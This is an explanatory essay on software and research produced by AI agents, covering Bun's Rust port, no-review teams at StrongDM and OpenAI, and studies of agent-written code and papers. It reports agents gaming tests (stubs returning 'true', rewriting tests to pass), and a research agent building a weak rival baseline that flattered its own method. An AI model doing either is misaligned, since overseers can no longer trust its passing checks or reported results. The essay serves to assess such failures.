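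He could not have read all the code the agents added. At 300 lines an hour, a person reading day and night for 11 days would get through about 79,000 lines, less than a tenth of the total. For the rest, he relied on the tests and on the model reviewers, whose work he had sampled.

Sumner's knowledge of Bun probably made those samples more useful than a stranger's. He had written the original program and once ported another large piece of code from Go to Zig by hand. The literal translation also kept a structure his team already knew. Sumner says the new code feels very similar to the old, which would make it far easier to maintain than a million lines with an unfamiliar design. No outsider seems to have reviewed the port's maintainability.

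### What more than a million assertions missed

At the merge, Bun passed its whole test suite on every platform, and Sumner reports that nobody had skipped or deleted a test. On Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests and made 1,386,826 assertions (individual checks of a result), or about 23 per test. A test can repeat one check in a loop, so the suite covers fewer different behaviours than the number of assertions.

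By July, users and developers had found 19 regressions, all of which the team had fixed. One of them came from a line in the part of Bun that updates a web page while a developer edits its source. In simplified form, the two versions were:

```
Zig:   assert(insertStale(file) == expected)
Rust:  debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected)
```

This line adds a file to the record of what needs updating and checks that the file is in the expected position. In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so Bun has to add the file before checking its position.

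In Rust, `debug_assert!` is a macro, which the compiler expands into other code. In a debug build, which developers use for testing, that code performs the check. In a release build, which users get, the compiler saves time by removing the whole expression, including the call that adds the file. Without that call, Bun failed to update some pages that used React, a library for building interfaces, and showed an error about a missing property.

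Both lines are valid code, so the compiler reported no error. A reviewer comparing them would see the same function, the same argument and the same expected value. Tests on a debug build could not find the fault, because the line works there. Only a test on a release build with the right combination of React, page setup and edited file could have found it, and since every test passed, the suite cannot have contained one.

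More tests of Bun's ordinary features might not have helped, but a search for every `debug_assert!` that changes something as well as checking it probably would have. Several of the other regressions Sumner describes also came from differences between the languages:

- A Zig function ignored a stray byte at the end of some text, while the Rust function that replaced it stopped the whole program.
- Zig processed colour codes before it inserted a package's name into a message, and the Rust version did so afterwards. It mistook part of the name's formatting for a code and displayed "oxfmt" as "oxfmtr".
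- Bun's Zig releases for macOS and Linux left out checks for access beyond the end of a list, and Rust keeps them. The agents had copied an old mistake of this kind from the Zig code, and the Rust version crashed on it instead of writing to the wrong memory.

An existing test suite checks for mistakes that its developers expected or had already made. Translation introduces new kinds of mistakes, which the old tests catch only by chance. Fuzzing the Rust version, with the Zig version as a reference implementation, could have helped find them. Sumner describes reviewers that compared the source code of the two versions, but doesn't mention fuzzing to compare their behaviour.

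Nineteen regressions is a small number for a program of this size, but it includes only those that people had found and reported. Until August, the port was available mainly in canary builds, early versions for people willing to test them.

### Unsafe code, fuzzing and the first users

The port was supposed to prevent memory errors, but a literal translation of Zig needs many "unsafe" blocks, where the compiler does not fully check for such errors. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which the team generated with AI a week after the merge, counted 13,365 of these blocks and concluded that most could be removed. In July, Sumner still put the number at about 13,000. The blocks covered about 27,000 of 780,000 lines, or around 4% of the code, and 78% of them were one line long.

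Code marked unsafe can still be correct, and the label shows readers where to check. An unsafe function without the label is worse, and someone reported one on GitHub within two days of the merge. According to *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), ordinary code could use the function to create a reference to memory that no longer existed, which Rust is supposed to prevent outside unsafe blocks. The proposed fix was to mark the function as unsafe, which would alert programmers to the danger, but they would still have to avoid it wherever they used the function.

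According to the report, the code failed even basic checks by Miri, a tool that runs Rust code and detects violations of the memory rules. *Bun gains Miri, fixes install dedupe, and tightens UB* (2026) records that Sumner added Miri tests three days after the merge, along with a fix for another serious memory fault. The tests at first covered only selected parts written purely in Rust, but by July, Sumner wrote, they covered a growing share of the code. The agents could have used Miri during the port, since they already had workflows for fixing whatever a tool reported.

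More checks followed the merge. Anthropic's Claude Code Security reviewed the code in 11 rounds, and the team addressed its findings. This is another Claude product, so it may miss some of the same problems as the original reviewers. The team also set up continuous fuzzing of Bun's parsers, the parts that read formats such as JavaScript, CSS and YAML. The fuzzer looks for inputs that reach new parts of the code. By July, it had run the parsers 100 billion times and led to about 15 proposed fixes, which Claude wrote and people reviewed. Parsers suit fuzzing because they take text and either handle it or fail. The fuzzing doesn't cover network connections or file operations.

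Some products used the Rust version before its stable release. Claude Code switched to it on 17 June, two months before that release, and started 10% faster on Linux. Sumner writes that barely anyone noticed any other change. In July, Willison reported a way to make Claude Code print its embedded Bun version, and his copy printed 1.4.0, which did not yet have a stable release. Prisma, which makes database tools, launched a public test of its hosting service on the port. One of its developers told Sumner that the old version had leaked memory and failed to recover its database connections after a pause, and that the Rust version handled both cases perfectly.

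Claude Code is a substantial test because many people run it, but it is one program that uses only some of Bun's functions, and Anthropic could fix faults quickly because it owned both. The Prisma result comes from outside Anthropic, but Sumner chose to quote it.

### Andrew Kelley's objections

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, replied the day after Sumner's post. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026), he concedes that Sumner did something he had not believed the technology could do. Kelley has an interest in the dispute. Bun used to give his Zig Software Foundation $60,000 a year, the payments stopped after Anthropic bought Bun, and he says relations with Sumner have broken down.

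Sumner wanted the port because the test suite had let so many bugs through in the old code. Kelley's strongest objection is that Sumner then trusted the same suite to catch errors in a million lines of new code.

Part of the answer is that the tests could justify the port without finding the faults both versions shared. They only had to show that the new version was about as good as the old one. Rust would then help with the memory bugs that the tests had missed. But Kelley is right that a test suite with gaps when used on the old program has the same gaps when used on the new one, and the tests missed the 19 regressions because of those gaps.

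Kelley also calls the new code unreviewed. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) defends the port as serious engineering, citing its guide, trial run, reviewers and gradual testing. These procedures are a defense against the charge of carelessness, but no person read most of the code, so the disagreement is partly over whether review by a model counts as review.

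Kelley also argues that projects remove bugs by spending engineering time on them, whatever the language. Sumner's best evidence against this is a memory leak in Bun's bundler. After 2,000 builds in one process, the old version used 6,745 megabytes of memory and the new one used 609. His team had tried to fix such leaks in Zig but did not merge the attempt, partly because Zig lacks Rust's automatic clean-up and they felt less sure of the result. This is evidence that Rust was useful to his team, but a team with more time or different habits might still have fixed the leak in Zig.

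Kelley is more convincing on the other improvements. Sumner credits the port's 2% to 5% speed gain partly to optimisation across languages when the program is assembled, and Kelley replies that Zig had always supported this. Kelley also says that the program shrank because of engineering that Bun could have done in Zig. Sumner's own figures largely support this. The Linux version shrank by 18 megabytes, of which the initial port accounted for 6.8. Sumner writes that even this part was mostly because the old code had overused a Zig feature that runs code during compilation.

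Kelley suspects that the team did this work to improve the story, and that this is why the post took two months to appear. Gergely Orosz, in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, gives another reason for the delay, which is that Sumner did not want to say much while US export controls kept Fable out of use.

Two of the disputes remain open. Sumner writes that his team had been fuzzing Bun's functions around the clock before the port, while Kelley says the team told him in calls that they were not fuzzing anything. Both could be true if the fuzzing began after those calls. Kelley also asks how long the Rust version takes to compile. The Zig compiler, which is about as large as the Zig version of Bun, takes 16 seconds to build from scratch and 90 milliseconds to rebuild after a small edit. Sumner's post gives no comparable figure for Bun, and slower builds would delay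 everyone who works on it every day.

### Regressions in version 1.4

The first stable version of Bun in Rust came out on 20 August 2026. *Bun 1.4* (Sumner and colleagues, 2026) announces more than 2,900 fixed issues and many new features. Willison noticed that the announcement played down the port. Because the port and the new features shipped together, a fault in version 1.4.0 could come from either, which makes it hard to judge the port by how the release performed.

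Two weeks later, Sumner's *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) listed 202 fixed issues, 15 of them labelled regressions in 1.4.0. The team had already fixed the 19 faults known in July, so these were probably new. Some affected common tasks. Web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less could stop too early. On macOS, names supplied by a company's private network could fail to resolve. A command to delete a folder and its contents gave an error, which affected Prisma's database package. Bun's bundler could leave out code that a program needed.

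None of the 15 involved reading file formats, so continuous fuzzing of the parsers would probably not have found them. The notes don't show which came from the port. At least one probably didn't. It was an error that occurred when a program converted a list containing itself to text. The JavaScript engine normally handles that conversion, and the agents did not translate the engine, which is written in C++.

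The same release fixed a security weakness. When a program makes an encrypted connection, it checks that the server's certificate matches the name of the site it is connecting to. Bun could instead check the certificate against a name in the request's Host header. Some programs copy that header from their users, so an attacker who could redirect the connection might choose a name for which they held a valid certificate. The notes call this an insecure default and urge affected users to upgrade. They do not label it a regression, so it may be older than the port. The public catalogue of security vulnerabilities appears to have no entries for version 1.4, but that version is less than two months old.

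Bun 1.4.1 introduced two more regressions, according to the notes for version 1.4.2. One stopped programs that use the web framework Elysia from loading after bundling, and the other kept memory in use for too long. Both arose in ordinary development after the port, so some of the faults in 1.4.0 might have appeared even if Bun had stayed in Zig.

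## Teams that ship code no person has read

Sumner read part of the Bun port and sampled the work of his reviewing agents. Some teams no longer do even that. One team at StrongDM, which sells software that controls who can access a business's servers and databases, forbids people to review code. A team at OpenAI allows human review but doesn't require it. Both teams have described what they do instead.

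### StrongDM's hidden scenarios

*Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a three-person team at StrongDM that McCarthy, the company's co-founder and chief technology officer, started with two colleagues in July 2025. The team's two main rules are that people must not write code and must not review it. Agents work from a specification until the result meets the team's checks. McCarthy calls this arrangement a software factory.

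The team began with ordinary tests, but the agents took shortcuts. A function that always returns "true" passes a narrow test but does nothing useful. An agent could also rewrite a test stored with the code to match whatever the code did.

The team then turned to scenarios, each describing something a user would do from beginning to end. In a made-up example, a new employee asks for access to a spreadsheet, gets it when a manager approves, and loses it after changing departments. The team often keeps its scenarios outside the codebase, where the coding agents can't see them. McCarthy compares them to a holdout set, the data that machine-learning researchers keep out of training to test the model later.

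A model judges how the scenarios turn out. Much of the team's software contains AI agents, so the same scenario can go differently each time, and passing once is weak evidence that the software works. The team instead estimates what share of all runs through all scenarios would probably satisfy the user, and calls this share "satisfaction".

The software also has to work with outside services, and running thousands of scenarios against the real ones would exceed their usage limits. The team therefore had agents build imitations, which it calls digital twins, of Okta, Jira, Slack, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets. Willison, who visited the team in October 2025, writes in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (2026) that, as he understood it, an agent received a service's public documentation and wrote a self-contained program that behaved the same way. Jay Taylor, who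 created the twins, added that the team tested them against popular client libraries, the ready-made code that other programs use to connect to each service. Other people wrote those libraries, so they can expose some mistakes that a twin and the team's own software share.

People still decide what the software should do, which scenarios it must handle and which constraints matter. StrongDM also leaves "systems-level correction" to people, which presumably means changing the factory when it keeps producing bad results. Someone must also decide what level of satisfaction is high enough.

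The team has published a modest amount of code. One released program, which stores agents' conversation histories, has about 32,000 lines in three languages. For the coding agent at the centre of the factory, the team released only a specification, in three text files that readers can give to their own agents. McCarthy suggests that a team spending under $1,000 a day on tokens per engineer has room for improvement. Willison estimates this at $20,000 a month and writes that the approach would interest him far less at that price.

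McCarthy publishes no satisfaction scores or defect rate, and there appears to be no outside audit. But the conversation store is public, so someone could test it the way Regehr tested the C compiler.

An audit would be useful because the factory's code seems to have reached a commercial security product. StrongDM lists StrongDM ID, a system for identifying users and agents, among the team's products. The security company Delinea has since bought StrongDM, and Yubico (2026), which makes hardware security keys, announced in March that its keys would work with Delinea's platform and StrongDM ID. Customers will be able to require a person to use a physical key to approve a risky step, such as releasing agent-written code, but that person could approve the release without reading the code.

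### What a satisfaction score can miss

A high satisfaction score is only as good as the model that awards it. Suppose that a share s of the runs would really satisfy a user, and that the judge wrongly passes a share f of the others. If it accepts all the good runs, the team will measure

satisfaction = s + (1 − s) × f

If 90% of runs are good and the judge misses half of the failures, the measured success rate is 95%. Thousands of extra runs would make that estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 90%.

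Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* makes a related objection. Having one person test another's code is useful largely because the two bring different assumptions. That difference shrinks when similar models write and judge the code, as in the Bun port. StrongDM's human-written specifications and the client libraries reduce this problem but don't remove it.

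Hidden scenarios also become less independent with use. Willison describes agents running them constantly while the software is being built. If the coding agents learn which scenarios failed and try again until the score rises, they are fitting the code to those scenarios, even if they never see the text. Machine-learning researchers have the same problem when they consult a holdout set too often. The usual remedy is a second set that nobody uses until the end, but McCarthy doesn't say whether his team has one.

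Security makes scenarios harder to choose. A scenario can show that an employee gets the access a manager approved, but an access system must also refuse everyone else, however strange their request. Ordinary user stories won't cover most of the ways an attacker might ask. The team could write hostile scenarios and fuzz the software, but McCarthy's account doesn't mention either.

Stanford Law School's article concedes that agent-written code may turn out better than human code, but its author worries more that when such code fails, nobody will understand why or know how to fix it. Regehr repaired a compiler he had never read, which suggests that this worry is too pessimistic, although he needed his knowledge of C to do it. The article is more persuasive about accountability. It says that no industry standard defines a sufficient satisfaction score, so a customer who learns how the software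 was tested still can't tell whether the testing was adequate.

### OpenAI's million lines with optional review

OpenAI's experiment produced much more code. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal product for which Codex wrote all the code, tests and documentation. The team started with an empty repository in late August 2025. Five months later, the repository held about a million lines, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, which are proposed changes that others can inspect before they are added to a shared codebase. Three engineers directed the agents at first, and the team later grew to seven. Hundreds of OpenAI employees have used the product, and some people outside the company are testing an early version. Lopopolo works for OpenAI, which sells Codex.

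The engineers describe tasks in prompts. For each task, Codex reviews its own changes, requests reviews from other agents, and revises the code until they all approve it. People may review pull requests but don't have to, and agents often merge their own.

Agent reviewers are only one of the replacements for reading:

- Codex can start a separate copy of the application for each change, operate it through a browser, and read its logs and speed measurements. It can record a video of a bug and another of the repaired program.
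- Custom programs enforce the architecture. Each part of the product has fixed layers, and code in one layer may depend only on certain others. The error messages tell the agent how to repair a violation.
- Background agents look for code that departs from the team's written principles and propose small repairs. A person can review most of these in under a minute.

The team added the background agents because Codex copies whatever patterns it finds in a repository, including bad ones. Engineers had been spending every Friday, a fifth of their week, cleaning up what they called "AI slop" in code that had already passed its checks.

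People choose the priorities, turn users' complaints into criteria an agent can meet, and judge the outcome. When an agent gets stuck, an engineer works out which tool or instruction is missing and has Codex add it. Lopopolo writes that the product "ships, deploys, breaks, and gets fixed", but he doesn't say how often it breaks or mention any outside audit. He also says nobody knows yet how the architecture of such a codebase will hold up over years.

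The team could estimate a defect rate without reading everything. If an expert read 300 randomly chosen pull requests and found no serious fault, the team could reasonably conclude that fewer than about 1% of all its pull requests have one, assuming the expert recognises serious faults. The pull requests average 667 lines, so at 300 lines an hour the reading would take about 670 hours, or four months of full-time work. That is expensive for a small team, but a company of OpenAI's size could afford it.

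### Why a team might stop reading

The best argument for these practices is that a person can read only so much code. Lopopolo's engineers each averaged 3.5 pull requests a day. At 667 lines per pull request and a reading speed of 300 lines an hour, reading them all would have taken each engineer nearly eight hours a day, leaving too little time to direct the agents.

Human review is also less reliable than its reputation suggests. In METR's study of SWE-bench patches, maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human-written patches, even though their projects had already merged them. At the company described below, people left written comments on only about 39% of pull requests even before AI wrote most of them. A team that gives up human review may therefore be giving up only a quick approval.

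Tests can also find faults that are hard to spot by reading the code. The faulty `debug_assert!` line in Bun looked almost identical to the correct original, but a test on a release build would have exposed it. A program can run thousands of such tests an hour.

Finally, a mistake may do less harm than the delay needed to prevent it. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce far more than people can inspect, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". Cursor accepted a steady rate of errors in its browser for the same reason. The argument is sound for an internal tool whose users report a broken button and get a fix within hours. It is much weaker for access control, because an attacker who finds a security flaw won't report it, and a later fix won't recover stolen data.

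Some developers review their agents' work selectively. One developer, writing on slhck.info, uses several coding agents and wants to check the work after an agent has explored a problem, before major design decisions, when one session hands over to another, and before a release. He finds that agents can make a change that makes sense in the surrounding code but is wrong for the product. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on Lopopolo's post, similarly recommends focusing human attention where it matters most. That works only if developers can predict where the serious mistakes will be, and tests that already pass give little help with that.

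### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

METR studied whether maintainers would merge patches written by AI agents. The study covered 95 problems from three widely used Python projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, and patches by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. METR asked the maintainers to review as they normally would, with a few exceptions. They couldn't run the projects' automated checks, so they relied on METR's word that the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. They also had to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

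To adjust for the maintainers' inconsistency, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by the 68% rate for human patches, so a rate of 34% became 50%. The average acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below the benchmark score before the adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterwards. These gaps imply that the maintainers rejected about 61% of the patches that passed the tests, or about 42% after the adjustment, which METR describes as roughly half.

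Hiding the tests did not prevent these failures. SWE-bench agents don't see the tests that decide whether they have fixed a problem, which makes it harder to write code just to pass them. But the tests still miss anything the test writers did not think to check. StrongDM's scenarios have the same weakness, although a scenario that covers a whole user story probably catches more than a test of one small repair.

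Some rejections would not matter to StrongDM or OpenAI. Lopopolo says his team accepts code that people find unattractive as long as it is correct and later agents can work with it, so rejections for faulty behaviour count most against unread code. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the newer Claude Opus 4, many patches moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality.

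The choice of verifier also changes how capable a model appears. METR estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes on these problems when success meant passing the tests, and about 8 minutes when it meant approval by maintainers. METR warns that both estimates are rough because most of the tasks were short.

Tests can also be too strict. METR had maintainers review rejected patches for 27 problems, and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for one of them. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that a project's tests often check for one particular solution, so a different and equally good one can fail.

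More recent evidence comes from FrontierCode, a benchmark that the coding-agent company Cognition published in June 2026 to measure whether maintainers would merge a patch. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) reports that the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the hardest group of problems. This figure comes from a vendor's blog and doesn't show how often maintainers would reject ordinary work, but it suggests that better models have not closed the gap on difficult tasks.

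### A company that doubled its pull requests

METR's maintainers reviewed isolated patches. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a whole company produces more code than its people can review. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a business-software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

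The developers reached the target in ten months. By April 2026, the company's label for AI-authored work was on about 90% of pull requests.

| | Before the target | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size, in changed lines | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment in review | 39% | 21% |
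| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

The first row is an increase of 2.09 times, but AI may not have caused all of it. He and his colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and used that developer's colleagues in the same months to account for other changes at the company. Their main estimate of AI's effect is 1.46 times. They also checked whether developers had split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target, and found that the pieces had grown.

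The company's pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. If the percentages in the table cover the same periods, people reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but about nine times as many went without human review. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout and approved twice as many without comment.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change stayed about the same. They regard the merge rate as essentially flat, although the unmerged share grew from 9% to 15%. The merge rate measures only how much work passes the company's review, and that review became easier to pass.

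Reversals are better evidence, because somebody has to notice a problem after the merge. But they miss bugs that an engineer repairs with a new change instead of undoing the old one, and agents make such repairs easy. The fix for the Bun crash caused by a placeholder of 64 would have counted as an ordinary bug fix. The number of faults can also grow while the reversal rate stays constant. If 1% of changes are bad, tripling the number of changes triples the number of bad ones, and the company may have no more people to deal with them.

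Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests at the same level of AI use. He and colleagues could not tell whether developers were clearing a backlog of old bugs or repairing new ones that agents had introduced. They found that developers who merged AI-authored work were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository within two weeks. That test would miss a fault that surfaced later or that a colleague repaired.

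The study did not measure security flaws, outages or how hard the code is to maintain. The earlier research it reviews is mixed on maintenance. Some studies found that AI-generated code brings technical debt, meaning shortcuts that make later work harder, and that developers revise agents' code more often than other code. But in a controlled experiment by Borg and colleagues, developers who extended code that others had written with AI had no more trouble than those who extended ordinary code. That experiment involved people working with AI, so it is weaker evidence about code that no person has read.

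Open-source projects also merge much unread code, usually without a stated policy of doing so. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people with AI closed without explicit review. Occasional contributors using AI got faster approval and less scrutiny than a project's core members. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related projects from 224 organisations. Among people who run many agents at once, fewer than 30% of merged pull requests had been formally reviewed by someone other than the author. But the same group's review rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before the study could detect any AI-written changes, so agents can't fully explain why its rate differs from that of other developers.

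When people do review AI-written code, the review seems to take longer. At He and colleagues' company, AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the merge, adjusted for size. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. He and colleagues saw no increase in rounds, so the extra effort may take different forms in different places.

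AI can help with code review but doesn't eliminate the work. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 79% of developers who answered the question used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. Only 13% to 23% let it write review comments by itself, and 89% checked whether AI comments on the changes they were reviewing were valid. The survey found no sign that AI review removed the difficulties caused by having more code to review. Interviews suggested that developers turned to AI review because they already had too much to read.

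### More code and fewer extra releases

When pull requests double, the amount of software that reaches users may grow by less. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. Together, the tools raised the number of commits by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and the number of releases by 30%.

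The difference between 180% and 30% is partly due to what the researchers counted. The larger figure includes agents that work by themselves on a remote machine. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not estimate these agents' effect on releases because the agents can't publish a release directly. Without them, commits rose 140%, which is a fairer comparison with 30%, though the gap is still large. Agents that work alongside a developer raised lines of code by 741% and releases by 20%, so about seven times as many new lines of code were written per release.

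Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by the work that people still do between writing code and releasing it, such as review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code does little to make up for a shortage of human effort. Suppose, for illustration, that code c and human work h count equally at one stage of production. At that elasticity,

output = (0.5 × c^(−3) + 0.5 × h^(−3))^(−1/3)

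If both start at 1 and only the code increases, 2.8 times as much code raises output by 24%, and unlimited code raises it by 26%.

This is also the economic case for StrongDM's rule. If human review limits what a company can ship, a faster agent brings almost no benefit until the company removes that limit. But the model treats review only as a cost of production and has no term for the harm done by a bad release, so it can't show whether the extra output would be worth having.

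Releases are weak evidence of quality, since a project can publish a faulty version as easily as a good one. Demirer and colleagues therefore looked at whether people used the new apps in four marketplaces. The number of new apps had grown overall since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not grown in any of the four. A larger share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience. The new apps may be worse, or there may be too many for people to discover, and the researchers can't tell which. Their data leave out software that companies build for themselves, such as OpenAI's internal product.

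## Research papers and experiments produced by agents

Faults in a research paper may be harder to notice than faults in a program, because people who use a program often see that something is wrong, while most readers of a paper see only its conclusions. Even if the code behind the paper ran without an error, the experiment may not have answered the question, the comparison may have been unfair, or the conclusion may not follow from the results.

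Researchers usually rely on other experts to check research, but expert judgements are inconsistent. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) describes two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. An acceptance is even weaker evidence of quality if a developer can submit many generated papers and not disclose the rejections. If each of 20 weak papers has a 10% chance of acceptance, there is an 88% chance that at least one is accepted.

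### Two questions from unpublished papers

To get a better-informed verdict, Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent the central research question of a paper that was not yet public, then asked the paper's authors to review its output. The agent could not have memorised the answer or found it online, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question. Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026.

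The first question was whether a language model's personality can be split into traits that researchers control separately by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. For the second, the agent had to design an alarm for TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The alarm had to go off when new data made the model less accurate, stay silent when the data changed harmlessly, and use some feature specific to this type of model.

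The questions contained no hints about promising approaches. Each run used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a harness that works with models from different companies. The agent had $3,000 in API credits, rented GPUs, its own virtual machine and web access. It could delegate work to subagents and get reviews from three outside AI reviewing tools and from a subagent that was given only the finished paper.

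People stepped in three times, to repair a bug in the harness, to extend the five-day deadline by a day after the agents had submitted drafts, and to ask for a more readable rewrite. The agents did all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, fetched reviews by email and typeset the papers. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing, one agent traced the fault to a missing system directory. This surprised the team's collaborators, since nine of the 11 who answered the question beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

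### Why the authors rejected both papers

On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personality traits got a 2 and the TabPFN paper got a 1.

The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and dropped all of them within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that signals from inside the model did not help. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. The agent's alternative alarm used only the model's predictions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data and 0.60 on real ones. Nguyen thought the alarm largely repeated earlier work. He also asked why the agent had written its own version of a rival method when the original code was public, since a weak version would make the agent's alarm look better by comparison.

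The other agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. It picked five traits, including "formal" and "cheerful", without a clear reason. It measured each trait mainly by counting words from a list associated with that trait. David Africa, who reviewed the paper, pointed out that this could be circular. If an agent trains a model on cheerful text and then counts cheerful words, the count may rise without much change in the model's personality, even when the experiment runs correctly.

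This agent did correct one unfair comparison late in the run, by testing a rival way of steering the model with the same training budget. The result overturned the agent's own main claim. Africa objected that little of interest remained afterwards.

The reviewers found some value in the work. Both said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas, and Africa thought one minor result might be new. But the agents tested those hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, and when the hypotheses failed, they quickly gave them up and moved to less ambitious claims.

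AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside review tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts. Both runs ended with less than half of the API budget spent, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have disqualified them before review.

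Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as good, and the result doesn't show that AI reviewers can do the experts' job. There is also evidence that AI reviewers are easy to fool. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a study in which they accepted up to 82% of deliberately fabricated papers in some of the tested set-ups.

### How much two case studies can show

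The harness might have caused these failures, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, its maker's own harness. The time and API budgets were the same, and a script restarted the agent if it stopped early. This agent found a real dataset, which was an improvement. But it spent most of its $3,000 trying out hypotheses and had only a few hundred dollars left when it began to write. The money ran out in just over two days. The experiments were again too small, and the paper made no new contribution.

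The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. One member of the core research team was also an author of the original TabPFN paper. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the study, the team acknowledges being known for a particular position in the debate about self-improving AI. According to the paper, some members think such self-improvement is unlikely to lead to runaway superintelligence soon. The task also required a paper, so an agent that had failed to answer the question could not simply report the failure.

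The verdict on these two papers still seems sound, because the faults are specific and the AI reviewers also found many of them. The study is much weaker evidence of how often agents fail. Before the runs, 12 collaborators gave a median forecast of a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. If that forecast was right and the runs were independent, there was a 49% chance that both papers would fall short.

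### Ten problems with a score

Claude Opus 4.8 did far better in an Anthropic fellowship study that scored every attempt. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in small, openly available models. The behaviours included deception, making claims that a source does not support, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

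Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. One attempt went roughly like this:

1. The agent reads a survey of earlier research and a leaderboard of everything the group has tried.
2. It proposes a training method and describes it in a short paper, before any result exists.
3. Monitoring models check that the code follows the rules and matches the paper.
4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
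5. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result.

For each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

Each problem had three to five benchmarks, and the program combined their scores using a geometric mean. If a method closes 60%, 60% and 5% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 42% but the geometric mean is 26%. A method that closes none of the gap on one benchmark scores zero overall. The program also disqualified any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. Without that rule, an agent might have scored well with a method that made the model safer but no longer useful.

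The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic. Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark per problem hidden from the agents to test whether the methods did well only on the chosen benchmarks. The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten problems. The researchers then used the hidden scores to choose which leading method to test further, so those scores were no longer a fully independent check of that method.

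The chosen methods also did better than the untrained model in almost every comparison using Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The gains persisted when the methods were applied to models up to 4.7 times larger. Using several benchmarks mattered because methods that agents had optimised against a single benchmark did not generalise.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

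Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety research, covering seven of the ten problems. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and the team then implemented it. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems.

Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people had to submit their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could revise theirs after every score. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea.

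The agents' figure is also the highest of about 150 noisy scores, so it is partly due to luck. If 150 methods were equally good and random variation typically moved a score by 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high.

On deception, the agents' lead over people was smaller than the headline numbers suggest. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, while six human proposals closed an average of 20%. But it also says that the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal, so at least one person came fairly close. A fairer test would give people the same GPU time as the agents and let them revise their ideas too.

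Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that began with one of the human proposals with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the results were similar. The starting point may not matter much when each attempt takes half an hour and returns a score.

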